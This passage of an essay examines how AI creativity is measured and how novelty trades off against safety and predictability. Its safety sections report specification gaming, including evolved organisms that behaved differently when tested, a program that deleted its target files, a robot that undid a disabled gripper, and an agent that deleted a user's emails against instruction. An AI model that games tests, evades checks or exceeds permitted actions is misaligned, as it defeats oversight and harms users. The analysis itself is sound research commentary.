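The annotators agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72), and GPT-5's scores on the same scale correlated with theirs at 0.73. The embedding distance from an episode to its nearest predecessor did worse, at 0.64. These figures are much better than AI judges usually get on fiction, but the question is also easier, because the judge is given all the earlier episodes and only has to decide whether the method changed.

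Measuring H-creativity requires a far larger comparison set than the one or few reference programs CreativeBench uses. Bhushan and colleagues collected between 877 and 3,747 public human solutions for each competition. An embedding model found the solutions nearest to the agent's, and GPT-5 rated how far the agent's approach differed from them, again from 0 to 4. GPT-5's agents averaged 1.42, compared with 0.74 for human gold medallists, but only 17 of the agents' 80 runs (21%) did well enough to win a medal.

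The comparison isn't quite fair to the humans. The medallists' methods all worked, while the GPT-5 average includes all the failures, and a failed method can easily be far from anything a competitor would publish. Comparing the medallists with GPT-5's 17 successful runs would be more informative. Among the medallists themselves, novelty rose from 0.29 for bronze to 0.52 for silver and 0.74 for gold. The 300 human labels measure novelty within a run, so they don't directly validate these historical scores either.

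A control experiment shows that a high novelty score can mean little. Bhushan and colleagues scored programs written for one competition against the human solutions to another. These programs averaged 2.39, while the agents working on the right problem averaged 1.42 with GPT-5 and about 0.8 with Qwen3-32B. The researchers see the gap as evidence that the agents weren't just acting at random. That is reasonable, but the result also means that ignoring the task is the easiest way to raise the novelty score.

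In GPT-5's runs, changes in novelty (P-creativity) from one episode to the next had almost no correlation with changes in performance (−0.02). In one run on diseases of cassava leaves, the agent reached the top novelty score of 4 on its fourth attempt. It then spent the rest of the run refining that approach and got the same accuracy six times in a row. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may be better at abandoning an approach that has stopped improving.

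### New settings or new directions?

*Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a task designed by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. An agent repeatedly edits a program that trains a small language model, keeping an edit only if it makes the trained model better at predicting text. Six models each made 100 attempts.

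The researchers counted novelty both by exact match and by variable. If an agent sets the learning rate to 0.02, then 0.03, then 0.04, these are three new ideas by exact match because the values differ. Only the first is new when counting by variable, because the other two change the learning rate again.

| Model | Edits kept | New by exact match | New by variable | Attempts that changed the same variables as the one before |
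|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 16 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 21 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.23 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 64 |

All six models look highly inventive when novelty is measured by exact match, with scores of 0.84 to 0.96. The scores fall to between 0.22 and 0.48 when it is measured by which variables the models changed, so more than half of every model's attempts went back to something it had already tried changing. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both scored low on this second measure, but GPT-5.5 once changed the same variables 13 times in a row, while DeepSeek kept switching to others and coming back.

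Breadth seemed to help. Across the six models, novelty by variable had a correlation of 0.79 with the final improvement, though with so few models this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Attempts that changed a new set of variables made up 37% of the total and produced 63% of the improvement. Timing may explain part of this, because early in a run most variables are untouched and the easy gains are still available. New directions and large improvements would therefore tend to occur together even if breadth had no effect. Zhao and colleagues used only one task, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether making a model explore more would improve its results.

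The share of edits kept is also a crude measure of value because it counts small and large improvements equally. Its correlation with the final improvement was negative (−0.63), though not statistically significant. GPT-5.5 had the most edits kept and the narrowest search. An objective check that records only success or failure can therefore be reliable and still reward cautious changes. It can also be wrong, since a program may pass by exploiting a faulty test.

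To measure historical novelty, Zhao and colleagues had a model read the agents' reasoning and count an idea as new unless the agent had explicitly based it on a paper, project or other outside source. The four models with readable reasoning scored 0.85 to 0.94. The score is much closer to a measure of citation than of novelty, because an agent that reuses a published trick from memory gets full credit unless it names the source.

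### Correct, new and important mathematics

Mathematics has the most reliable check on correctness of any field and a very large literature to search. A claim by an AI system has to pass three tests, and it makes sense to apply them in order of how definite their results are.

A surprising answer must first be correct. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program then verifies every step. This removes nearly all doubt about the steps, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Suppose a problem asks for nonzero whole numbers that satisfy an equation, but the formal version allows zero. If setting every number to zero satisfies the equation, Lean will accept that trivial solution.

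The next test is whether the result is already in the literature, which is easy to get wrong. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems posed by Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. His site had listed them as open only because he didn't know of a solution. Finding the papers was useful because mathematicians had lost track of them, but the solutions weren't new.

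Google DeepMind's *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports a more systematic attempt on about 700 of the problems that the site listed as open. The attempt resolved or made progress on 13, but more than half of those already had solutions in the literature. The paper concludes that the problems had stayed open more because they were obscure than because they were difficult. It also warns that a model may reproduce a proof from its training data without anyone recognising the source.

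A search that finds nothing should raise confidence that a result is new, but by how much depends on how likely it was to be new before the search. Suppose 60% of such solutions are already in print and a careful search finds an existing solution 80% of the time. After one search finds nothing, the chance that the result is old is still 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.40), or 23%. If a second search of the same quality also finds nothing, the chance falls to about 6%, but only if that search could find what the first one missed. A second person typing the same terms into the same database adds nothing, while a specialist who knows that an older field used a different name for the same object may add much more.

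The last question is whether the result is significant, which no program can verify. A famous problem makes both significance and novelty easier to judge. If many people have tried to prove a conjecture, experts have already said that they want the answer, and at least one of them would probably have noticed a published solution. In May 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. With a minor problem that few people have looked at, experts may not care about the answer, and an existing solution may have gone unnoticed.

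The amount of material to assess is becoming a difficulty. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If an expert needed 20 hours to check one manuscript against the literature and judge its importance, the whole set would take 14,440 hours, or about seven years of full-time work. Formal proofs reduce only the time spent checking correctness, so specialists must still assess novelty and importance before anyone can say how many of the manuscripts contain discoveries.

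### Research ideas, before and after someone tries them

Outside mathematics, reviewers often have to guess whether a research idea will work, because there is no proof to check. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing to write ideas and to review human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. On average, the reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ones (5.64 out of 10 versus 4.84) but slightly less feasible.

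In a follow-up study by the same researchers, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 experts each received a human or an AI idea at random, spent over 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper on it. Other experts reviewed the papers blind. Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ones, which erased the AI ideas' earlier lead. Even novelty scores fell more for the AI ideas, perhaps because a vague proposal can sound original until someone has to specify the method. Bhushan and colleagues cite the result as a reason to doubt that recent AI discoveries reflect a dependable ability.

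Reviewers who rate an idea's novelty also tend to rely on memory, and may not recall the right paper. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for the sources of 50 AI-generated research documents. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased existing work, with methods that matched step by step, or borrowed heavily from it. Researchers who wrote the original papers confirmed the cases. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding them because the documents reused ideas in different wording.

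A rate like that could erase the AI ideas' lead in novelty over the human ideas in the first study by Si and colleagues. If 24% of the AI ideas there were copies and each deserved a novelty score four points lower than it got, the AI average would fall by 0.96 points, more than its lead of 0.80. Some of the human ideas may have been old as well, so a fair correction would require experts to search for sources for both sets under the same instructions.

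## Why does safety ask for predictable outputs, and must that cost creativity?

When a model invents a bad chess puzzle, a chess engine can reject it using little computing time. But someone who lets an AI agent send emails or change files can't always check its actions before they take effect. They have to decide beforehand what to allow, which requires some idea of what the agent will do.

### What an overseer needs to predict

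*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. It doesn't expect people to predict everything a system does, only its "validity", which means its performance, its safety or any other measurable result that matters to them. In one of the paper's examples, a client wants a marketing speech with original, perhaps even surprising, wording, so there is no point in predicting the text. But the client needs to know whether the speech will follow the outline, avoid offensive content and sell the product.

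The paper also compares self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of trips. Suppose half of the trips are on straight roads and half on winding ones. One car always succeeds on straight roads but only 25% of the time on winding roads, while another succeeds 62.5% of the time on both. Passengers can use the first car safely by keeping to straight roads, but the second car is unsafe on either kind of road.

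The Brier score measures this difference. It is the average squared gap between the predicted probability of success and the actual result, counted as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Predictions based on the type of road can score at best 0.09 for the first car and 0.23 for the second. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "validity envelope" for the conditions in which a system predictably works. If passengers insist on a 95% chance of success, the first car's envelope contains half of all trips and the second car's contains none.

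A good Brier score isn't enough, because a system can fail predictably. A car that crashes on every trip is perfectly predictable, and a model that uses the river every time it is asked for a metaphor is predictable too. The paper therefore looks for a Pareto front between validity and predictability instead of maximising either alone.

Several ordinary safeguards depend on this kind of prediction. Users who can't tell when a chatbot is likely to be wrong will rely on it too much or too little. A supervisor with a stop button needs enough warning to press it, and liability for harm often depends on whether someone could have foreseen it. Testing also depends on the system behaving predictably. If a system passes 300 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 1% of the time, but only in situations like the ones tested, and only if it hasn't started doing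 something new since then.

### Foreseeing the result but not the steps

A system's results can be predictable even when its individual steps surprise everyone. *Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well by making that move. So programmers who want a program to play better than any human have to give up predicting its exact moves, at least without a computer's help.

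They could still predict that Deep Blue would try to win. *Vingean uncertainty*, as Arbital defines it, is being less sure of a capable program's actions but more sure of their outcome. Suppose an observer has a 30% chance of guessing each of the program's moves correctly. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is less than one in a billion billion, yet the observer might be 99% sure that the program will win.

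This kind of confidence depends on knowing the program's goal and on the program having few ways to affect anything else. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but does know that it won't knock the board over. An agent with access to someone's email and files has far more options. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, report that one agent began deleting a user's emails despite an earlier instruction to ask first.

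That agent was still pursuing its task, so the user needed to foresee one kind of step as well as the result. But users don't have to predict each step exactly. A user can let an agent draft any reply without letting it delete or send anything. The wording can then be as unexpected as the task allows, because the user has restricted only the kinds of action the agent can take.

### Inventions and loopholes from the same search

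Knowing a system's goal is also less useful when the goal is slightly wrong. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down instead. An observer could have predicted a high reward and still been wrong about whether the blocks would be stacked.

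Inventive solutions can come from the same kind of search. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. Such an algorithm makes many candidate solutions, keeps the ones that score best, copies them with small random changes and repeats.

| What the researchers wanted | What the search found | Did it serve their purpose? |
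|---|---|---|
| A simulated creature that moves quickly over the ground | A tall, rigid body that fell over | No |
| A program whose output matches target files | A program that deleted the target files, so that it and other broken programs got perfect scores | No |
| A six-legged robot's fastest gait for each pattern of foot use, including one with no feet on the ground | The robot turned over and walked on its elbows | Yes |
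| Ways for a robot arm to push a box after the researchers had disabled its gripper | The arm hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, then picked the box up | It moved the box but undid the restriction |
| A small set of rules for forwarding a signal | A set that seemed too small to work but did | Yes |

All five results surprised the researchers, so surprise alone can't separate the inventions from the loopholes. In the last case, the experimenters suspected a fault in the scoring and tested the rules on every possible input. The rules passed every test because they relied on the order in which the software evaluated them.

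Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped Lego block on the same spectrum as AlphaGo's move 37 and say they have no objective way to tell the two kinds of solution apart. That seems right if we look only at the behaviour and the score. But many cases are easy to judge once we know what the researchers wanted. Nobody would call deleting the target files a repair, for example. The gripper is harder to judge because the answer depends on why the researchers disabled it. Reopening it was a fine solution if they wanted to see how an arm copes with damage, but a serious failure if they had disabled it for safety.

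A sudden perfect score should still make people suspicious. Lehman and colleagues note that a loophole is often easier for a search to find than the intended solution. Suppose one random candidate in 1,000 exploits a loophole and one in 100,000 solves the problem properly, and both get full marks. The first candidate with full marks then has a 99% chance of having used the loophole. This problem remains with a better search algorithm, which may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss, as Krakovna and colleagues explain.

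Researchers can often close a loophole without ruling out inventions. For the Lego task, they could also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. The arm could then stack the blocks by any method that met these requirements. A rule against all unexpected behaviour would have stopped the arm from flipping the block, but it would also have stopped the other robot from walking on its elbows.

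One of the stories shows why passing a test may not predict later behaviour. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop copying themselves when they received the inputs used in the test. Ofria then changed the test to use the same range of inputs as the normal environment, but some organisms started using their faster method only part of the time, which let them pass the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking each line of descent in the normal environment.

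Lehman and colleagues' collection shows that the same search methods can produce both exploits and inventions. But because they chose striking stories from 90 submissions, we can't use the collection to estimate how often a search produces either.

### Does a safety rule make the best output worse?

Varshney and Varshney (2023) argue more generally, in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, that safety necessarily makes creativity harder, whatever the search method. They start from mathematical limits on systems that combine familiar ideas. They define creativity as quality together with novelty, and measure novelty by Bayesian surprise relative to earlier work. Under these limits, higher quality means lower novelty on average, so only some combinations of the two are attainable. More combinations are attainable in a young field because people have explored fewer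 ideas. Fewer are attainable under safety requirements because these constrain the outputs.

But the best output in a smaller region can be just as good. In the earlier example of combining scores, the product of novelty and quality was 0.18 for the familiar output A, 0.36 for the moderately novel B and 0.19 for the very unusual C, so excluding C would not lower the best score.

If a safety rule excludes C, B is still available and the best score stays at 0.36, but if the rule excludes B, the best score falls to 0.19. No rule can raise the best score, because every output that passes the rule was available without it. A safety rule lowers the best score only when it excludes all of the best outputs as unsafe.

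These scores leave out harm, and counting it as part of quality changes the result. Suppose B is harmful enough to lower its quality from 0.6 to 0.2. Its product becomes 0.12, so C is now the best output with or without the rule. By this measure, the rule then causes no loss of creativity.

This removes the conflict only for someone who counts the harm. A user who wanted B may not care about harm to others and would still see the rule as a loss. The conflict also remains under Gaut's version of the value condition, since an effective but harmful B could still be good of its kind. The rule may be right in either case, but its supporters would have to justify the loss rather than deny it.

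The argument about the best possible output also leaves out a practical loss, which arises because a real model writes only a limited number of drafts. Suppose a draft's score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of nine drafts scores 0.9 on average. If a rule unrelated to quality rejects five of them, the best of the other four averages 0.8. With 99 drafts, rejecting 50 lowers the average best score only from 0.99 to 0.98. A developer can therefore recover most of this kind of loss by generating more drafts.

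A constraint can even help a limited search. Varshney and Varshney acknowledge that people are often more creative under constraints, but contrast this with their result about optimal systems. If we forbid "river" as a continuation of "Time is a" in the toy model, the share of "pickpocket" rises from 16% to 80% and that of "gravel" from 4% to 20%. The best metaphor the model can write is the same, but it appears five times as often. But safety rules don't usually have this effect, because they forbid harmful outputs rather than clichés.

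Varshney and Varshney think the conflict between safety and creativity rarely matters in practice. They point to uses that need only one of the two, such as boilerplate, which needs safety, and inspiring a human poet, which needs creativity. That is plausible for those two uses, but drug discovery needs both, because a proposed drug has to be new to be worth much and an unforeseen effect could hurt someone.

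A badly drawn rule is a different problem, because excluding B when it only looks harmful halves the best score without preventing any harm. A filter would make this mistake if it couldn't distinguish a murderer's threat in a novel from a real one. A more accurate rule could improve the novel without making anyone less safe.

### Search without a fixed goal

In the examples so far, somebody wants to maximise a score. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, discuss open-ended search, in which systems keep producing new things without one specific target. Biological evolution, for instance, has produced wings, parasites and human intelligence, although organisms only have to survive and reproduce.

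Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels at which such a system can depart from what its designer wants:

- The ideal objective is what the designer hopes to get, including safety.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually rewards.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if the search produces agents that can learn.

Human evolution shows how much these levels can differ. Natural selection rewarded reproduction, which gave people sexual desire, but people can satisfy that desire while using birth control. If we imagine that the ideal objective was a beneficial intelligence, this gap between explicit incentives and human desires was partly fortunate. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that much of what people value, including art and justice, would disappear if everyone only tried to maximise reproduction. If they are right, designers of open-ended systems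 may sometimes want agents to go beyond the incentives that produced them, which complicates safety.

Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the conditions for innovation but doesn't design the products. Strict control over what scientists study and share would slow discovery, while complete freedom could spread knowledge of new weapons. They don't claim to know the right balance and offer few firm recommendations.

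They suggest running a search for a while, copying it several times and letting each copy continue with different random choices. If the copies end up in similar places, the results are predictable in kind even though the details differ. In another experiment, a search would have to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that drives the robot into a wall. That is difficult because a search often learns that a behaviour is dangerous by trying it.

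### Novel but still learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, give open-endedness a formal definition that includes the observer. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as aircraft designs, and the observer tries to predict later ones from earlier ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error on artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

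- Novelty: for any t and any later artifact T, there is a still later artifact T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnability: for any artifact T, seeing more of the earlier artifacts lowers the error, so L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

Suppose an engineering student who has seen one aircraft design tries to predict later ones, with an expected error of 8 on the tenth design and 12 on the twentieth. After the student has seen five designs, the errors fall to 6 and 9. The twentieth design is harder to predict than the tenth in both cases, which fits the novelty condition, and seeing more designs reduces both errors, which fits learnability. A mouse would find the designs novel but learn nothing from them, and they would not be new to an alien who already knew everything about aircraft.

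Television static fails the novelty condition once a viewer has learned that every pattern is equally likely. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated kinds of noise, each switch is novel, but the earlier kinds don't help the viewer predict the next one.

The definition requires artifacts that people can't fully predict in advance but can learn from afterwards. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a system stops being open-ended for humans once its artifacts become too complex for people to follow. By then it may also be unsafe, because people can't give it informed guidance. An open-ended system therefore has to remain understandable, which is also part of what safety requires. But learnability is a weak form of understanding, because the student could learn to predict the next aircraft's shape without knowing whether it will fly.

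Sheth and colleagues use the same definition to argue that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable, so people can't reliably foresee harmful results. The unpredictability follows from the novelty condition if prediction means predicting the artifacts themselves. The claim about harmful results needs a further assumption about harm, since a program that invents ever stranger chess puzzles could satisfy the definition for a long time while remaining harmless. Sheth and colleagues similarly say that novelty and learnability alone don't imply that alignment will fail.

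Their worry is more convincing for agents that can act in the world. A safety test covers only existing artifacts, and the system may later produce something quite different. Sheth and colleagues therefore recommend repeated testing and human or automated oversight that adapts as the system changes. They also suggest limiting how complex or new each artifact can be compared with the last, which sacrifices some novelty to allow time to understand each step.

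They also describe a trilemma between safety, speed and novelty, in which improving any two necessarily worsens the third. For example, suppose reviewers have 40 hours a week and need two hours to check each novel artifact, so they can check 20. If the system produces 100 a week, they must slow it down, ask for more familiar artifacts that take less time to check, or leave 80 unchecked.

But "necessarily" is too strong. If better tools cut the checking time to 24 minutes, the same reviewers could check all 100. Safety would improve with no loss of speed or novelty. Sheth and colleagues' main example is a fast-growing ecosystem of AI agents in which an audit found 512 security weaknesses. This shows that growth can outpace safety work, but not that it must.

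### Surprises that a user can discard

Some unpredictability is useful when a person sees each output before it has any effect. Hauhio's *Enhancing Human Creativity with Aptly Uncontrollable Generative AI* proposes several ways to measure how much control a user has over a tool such as an image generator. The user states a goal, generates a set of pictures and records which ones meet the goal and which are valuable.

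Suppose the user generates 20 pictures, of which 12 meet the goal, 10 are valuable and 6 are both. The control coefficient is 12 ÷ 20 = 0.6, the value coefficient is 0.5, and the meaningful control coefficient, which counts only pictures that are both, is 0.3. The other 4 valuable pictures are not what the user asked for. If one of them leads the user to change the goal, the tool's failure to follow instructions has made the user more creative. Hauhio calls a tool "aptly uncontrollable" when the user can guide it but it still sometimes produces something outside the original goal.

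This is a proposal, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how much uncontrollability is best. But it helps explain why the same level of unpredictability can be welcome in one tool and dangerous in another. A user can easily discard the 10 pictures that have no value. If half of an agent's file changes were worthless, finding and undoing them could take longer than doing the work by hand.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes checks made before a system runs from checks on an output before anyone uses it. The second kind is easier because the checker can look at the output. It is often enough for pictures and stories, but it may come too late for actions with immediate effects.

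### What developers ask for and what models do

Developers' written rules draw a similar line between ideas and actions. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, encourages originality in creative work. It tells models to avoid the most expected response unless the user wants it, but also to stay within the limits of the user's request. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models allows them to reach novel and even controversial conclusions in an inquiry, but says they should have a strong default towards conventional, expected behaviour when they act.

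Anthropic asks for predictable outputs because a clever argument can lead to a terrible conclusion. Its constitution treats a serious conflict with values that most people share as a sign that the reasoning has gone wrong. This resembles the earlier advice to distrust a sudden perfect score. When a system meets many arguments for breaking a rule, most will probably be bad, so a strong default of following the rule will prevent more mistakes than it causes. It will also occasionally block an unconventional action that would have been right.

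Together, these rules would let a model write a startling poem about theft while refusing to steal. But the rules describe what a developer wants, and training may not separate writing about an act from doing it. For example, a model that learns not to deceive its users could also become worse at writing deceptive characters.

Role-playing tests from 2025 suggest that this happens. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues asked language models to play characters ranging from moral paragons to villains, and the portrayals became less faithful as the characters became less moral. The models had particular trouble with deceitful and manipulative characters, and often made them openly aggressive instead. That change makes a schemer a worse character and hardly a safer one, so the problem seems to come from a badly designed rule.

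The evidence that safety training caused the problem is indirect. The study compared finished models, which differ in many other ways, and a manipulative character may be harder to write than a kind one. A stronger test would compare copies of one model with and without safety training, and include difficult but virtuous characters. The study also measured faithfulness to a character, which is part of value but is weak evidence of novelty. Preference training can make stories more alike even when they contain nothing dangerous, so a dull villain isn't necessarily the result of safety training.

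Oversight also gets harder when people can't follow how a model reached its answer. Many models write out their reasoning first, and a person or another model can read it for signs of trouble. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Reasoning that is harder to follow doesn't necessarily lead to more original answers, and a model can reach a dull answer that way. The six-legged robot's gait, by contrast, was new and strange, but the researchers understood it as soon as they watched the video.

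## When does an unexpected output deserve credit?

The six-legged robot that walked on its elbows received a perfect score for its gait. Whether it deserved credit depends on the kind of credit, which can be a score in an evaluation, a reward in training, or recognition as an author or discoverer. A score describes how good one output is. A reward changes what the system will produce next. Recognition depends on who first made or found something and how they did it.

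An output can earn a high score, a reward in training, or recognition for a discovery without earning the others. A model that proves a theorem someone else published decades ago may deserve full marks and a reward, but it hasn't discovered anything. The first proof of a famous conjecture would earn its author recognition even if it were written so badly that it scored poorly as exposition. A program that breaks out of its sandbox gets a high score in a test of hacking skill, though few developers would want to reward the same behaviour in an assistant that fixes spreadsheets. A developer who has just received six stories about lighthouse keepers may reasonably give a middling story about a beekeeper a bonus in training, even if it is no better than the others.

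### Should surprise count in an output's favour?

The case for crediting unexpected outputs usually starts from the fact that human norms can be wrong. A custom such as not pressing from the fifth line in Go reflects what has worked so far, and it can survive for centuries if good players never seriously try the alternative. AlphaGo's Move 37, which broke that custom, is the standard example. The best reply is that most departures from custom are mistakes, because most customs exist for a reason. This is a good reason to check an unexpected output before crediting it, but it becomes a weaker reason to withhold credit with each check the output passes.

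Value can also take years to show, as it did for the highly novel papers that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied. But most ignored work probably stays ignored because it isn't very good, and a grader can't give marks for value that someone might see years later. A training reward is harder to postpone than recognition from a journal or museum, which can revise its opinion. A developer can at least keep the odd outputs that graders disagreed about and have someone review them again before the next round of training.

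Another argument is that penalties teach conformity. Under some common training methods, declining to reward an odd answer has the same effect as penalising it. In group-relative methods, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and training raises or lowers the probability of each according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If three conventional answers get 1 and an unusual one that the grader can't judge gets 0, the average is 0.75, so training makes the unusual answer less likely (−0.75) and the others more likely (+0.25). Leaving the unusual answer out of the group avoids this, because the other three rewards then equal their own average and training changes nothing.

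A mistaken penalty is harder to notice than a mistaken reward. A model that has wrongly learned to write nonsense produces more nonsense for people to complain about, but if it has wrongly learned to avoid a good kind of answer, people no longer see the answers that would reveal the mistake.

The first objection to giving credit is that a good output may be luck. If a model writes 1,000 lines of verse and one is good, praising the model seems odd. That is a reason to withhold recognition, but hardly a reason to withhold reward, because reinforcement learning depends on lucky successes. When something the model rarely tries works, training makes the model try it more often. But luck can also come from the scoring. Suppose a judge scores 1,000 equally dull stories, with random errors that have a standard deviation of half a point. The top score will be about 1.6 points too high on average,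 and rewarding that story would teach the model nothing useful. Scoring the winner a second time removes most of the problem.

Specification gaming is more serious, because a system that gets credit for surprises may find surprising ways to cheat. But as with the Lego block, whoever set the task can rule out just the loophole and give separate credit for pointing it out.

Checking takes time, too, and the prospect of credit attracts more claims. If 5% of claimed discoveries are real and an expert needs 20 hours to check each claim, finding a real one takes an average of 400 hours. A one-hour screening that removes half of the false claims and none of the real ones would cut that to 230 hours. Journals could also make claimants do some of this work by requiring a formal proof or a documented search of the literature.

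The last worry is that people may come to rely on something they don't understand. The history of aspirin partly answers this. Doctors prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane worked out in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. By then, so many patients had taken it that doctors knew a lot about its effects. A new program that has passed forty tests has far less evidence behind it.

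### Five conditions and four cases

These arguments suggest five conditions for crediting an unexpected output: its value has been verified, it still appears novel after a real search, it meets the intended constraints, it can be repeated, and it comes with an explanation that others can use. Some kinds of credit don't require all five.

Four unexpected outputs serve as examples here. One is AlphaGo's move 37, and the other three are invented. In the first invented example, a model sampling at temperature 2 writes 1,000 lines, nearly all nonsense, and a person reading them finds "My father's watch has gone to seed". In the second, a program meant to sort lists of numbers always returns an empty list, and passes because the test only checks that no number comes before a smaller one. In the third, a model correctly proves a minor theorem that a Hungarian journal published in 1974.

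Value counts as verified when someone other than the maker has checked it, preferably with a method that doesn't share the maker's likely mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a fairly straightforward case, in which Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and outside labs tested them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* points out that the results are self-reported and haven't been through outside peer review. Still, a lab can measure binding without knowing who designed the protein. The watch line has no such test, so several independent readers have to judge its value.

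A claim that an output is novel needs a stated comparison set and a search that could have found a match. In Go, almost every position in the middle of a game is new, so the lack of an exact match shows little, and the search should cover whether players had used the idea in similar positions. For the watch line, an exact-phrase search would find a copy but could miss the same joke in other words.

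Some intended constraints go unwritten because they are obvious, such as not deleting the numbers one has to sort. But a grader who can add constraints after seeing an output can reject anything surprising. A fair test is whether the person who set the task would have stated the constraint if asked beforehand. By this test, a shoulder hit on the fifth line in Go violates no intended constraint, because no match organiser would have ruled it out.

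Repeatability can mean that others can check the result again or that the system can produce something as good again. Credit for a single work requires only the first, just as we credit a poet for a sonnet without asking them to repeat it. A claim about the system's ability requires the second, and one success is weak evidence of it. If one line in a sample of 100 is good, the system's true rate of good lines could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18.

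| | Move 37 | The watch line | The empty list | The old proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified value | Yes, another program later chose it too | Yes, if independent readers agree | No | Yes |
| New after a real search | Probably | Probably | Unlikely | No |
| Keeps to the intended constraints | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Repeatable | Yes | The line can be reread, but another as good may not come | Yes | Yes |
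| Explanation others can use | In part | Yes, readers can say why it works | Yes | Yes |
| **Evaluation score** | High | High for the line, low for the model | Zero | Full marks |
| **Training reward** | Yes | Yes, within limits | No | Yes |
| **Recognition** | Yes | Mostly for the person who found it | Only for reporting the fault | Not as discoverer |

An unexpected output can be repeatable and easy to explain and still not deserve credit. For example, a model might return an empty list that passes a developer's faulty test. If the model had instead written "your test accepts an empty list", that message would deserve a reward, because it would help the developer fix the test.

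Rewarding the watch line makes that line more common but may not teach the model to write others like it. Users could soon get the same line over and over, so the developer should reward it only while it remains rare.

The old proof deserves full marks if the question is whether the model can prove the theorem. But if the 1974 paper was in the training data, the model may only have reproduced the proof from there. Asking for a proof of a slightly altered theorem would help distinguish memorization from the ability to prove theorems.

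### Teaching a machine's ideas to grandmasters

An explanation that others can use doesn't have to be in words. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether some of the world's best chess players could learn new ideas from examples of play by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself.

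Much of what it learned was already familiar to people. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could predict many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity, although it had never seen a human game. Schut and colleagues wanted the ideas that were left over. Their search worked roughly like this:

1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. An idea that decides such a position is probably one the program learned late.
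2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a "concept vector", a set of weights on the network's internal numbers that gives a higher total at each step of the preferred line. If those numbers are (2, 5, 1) after a good move and (2, 3, 4) after a worse one, the weights (0, 1, 0) give 5 and 3. The method favours vectors that are mostly zeros, as this one is.
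3. They tested whether another program could learn the concept. The student was an early copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of those positions and took a test on others.
4. They tried to reconstruct each vector from patterns in AlphaZero's games, then from the same number of patterns in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match however many they used.

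Step 3 removed 97.6% of the concepts, and step 4 removed 27.1% of the rest. At those rates, 17 or 18 out of 1,000 concepts would get through both. But the novelty test compares concepts with games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use could pass as new.

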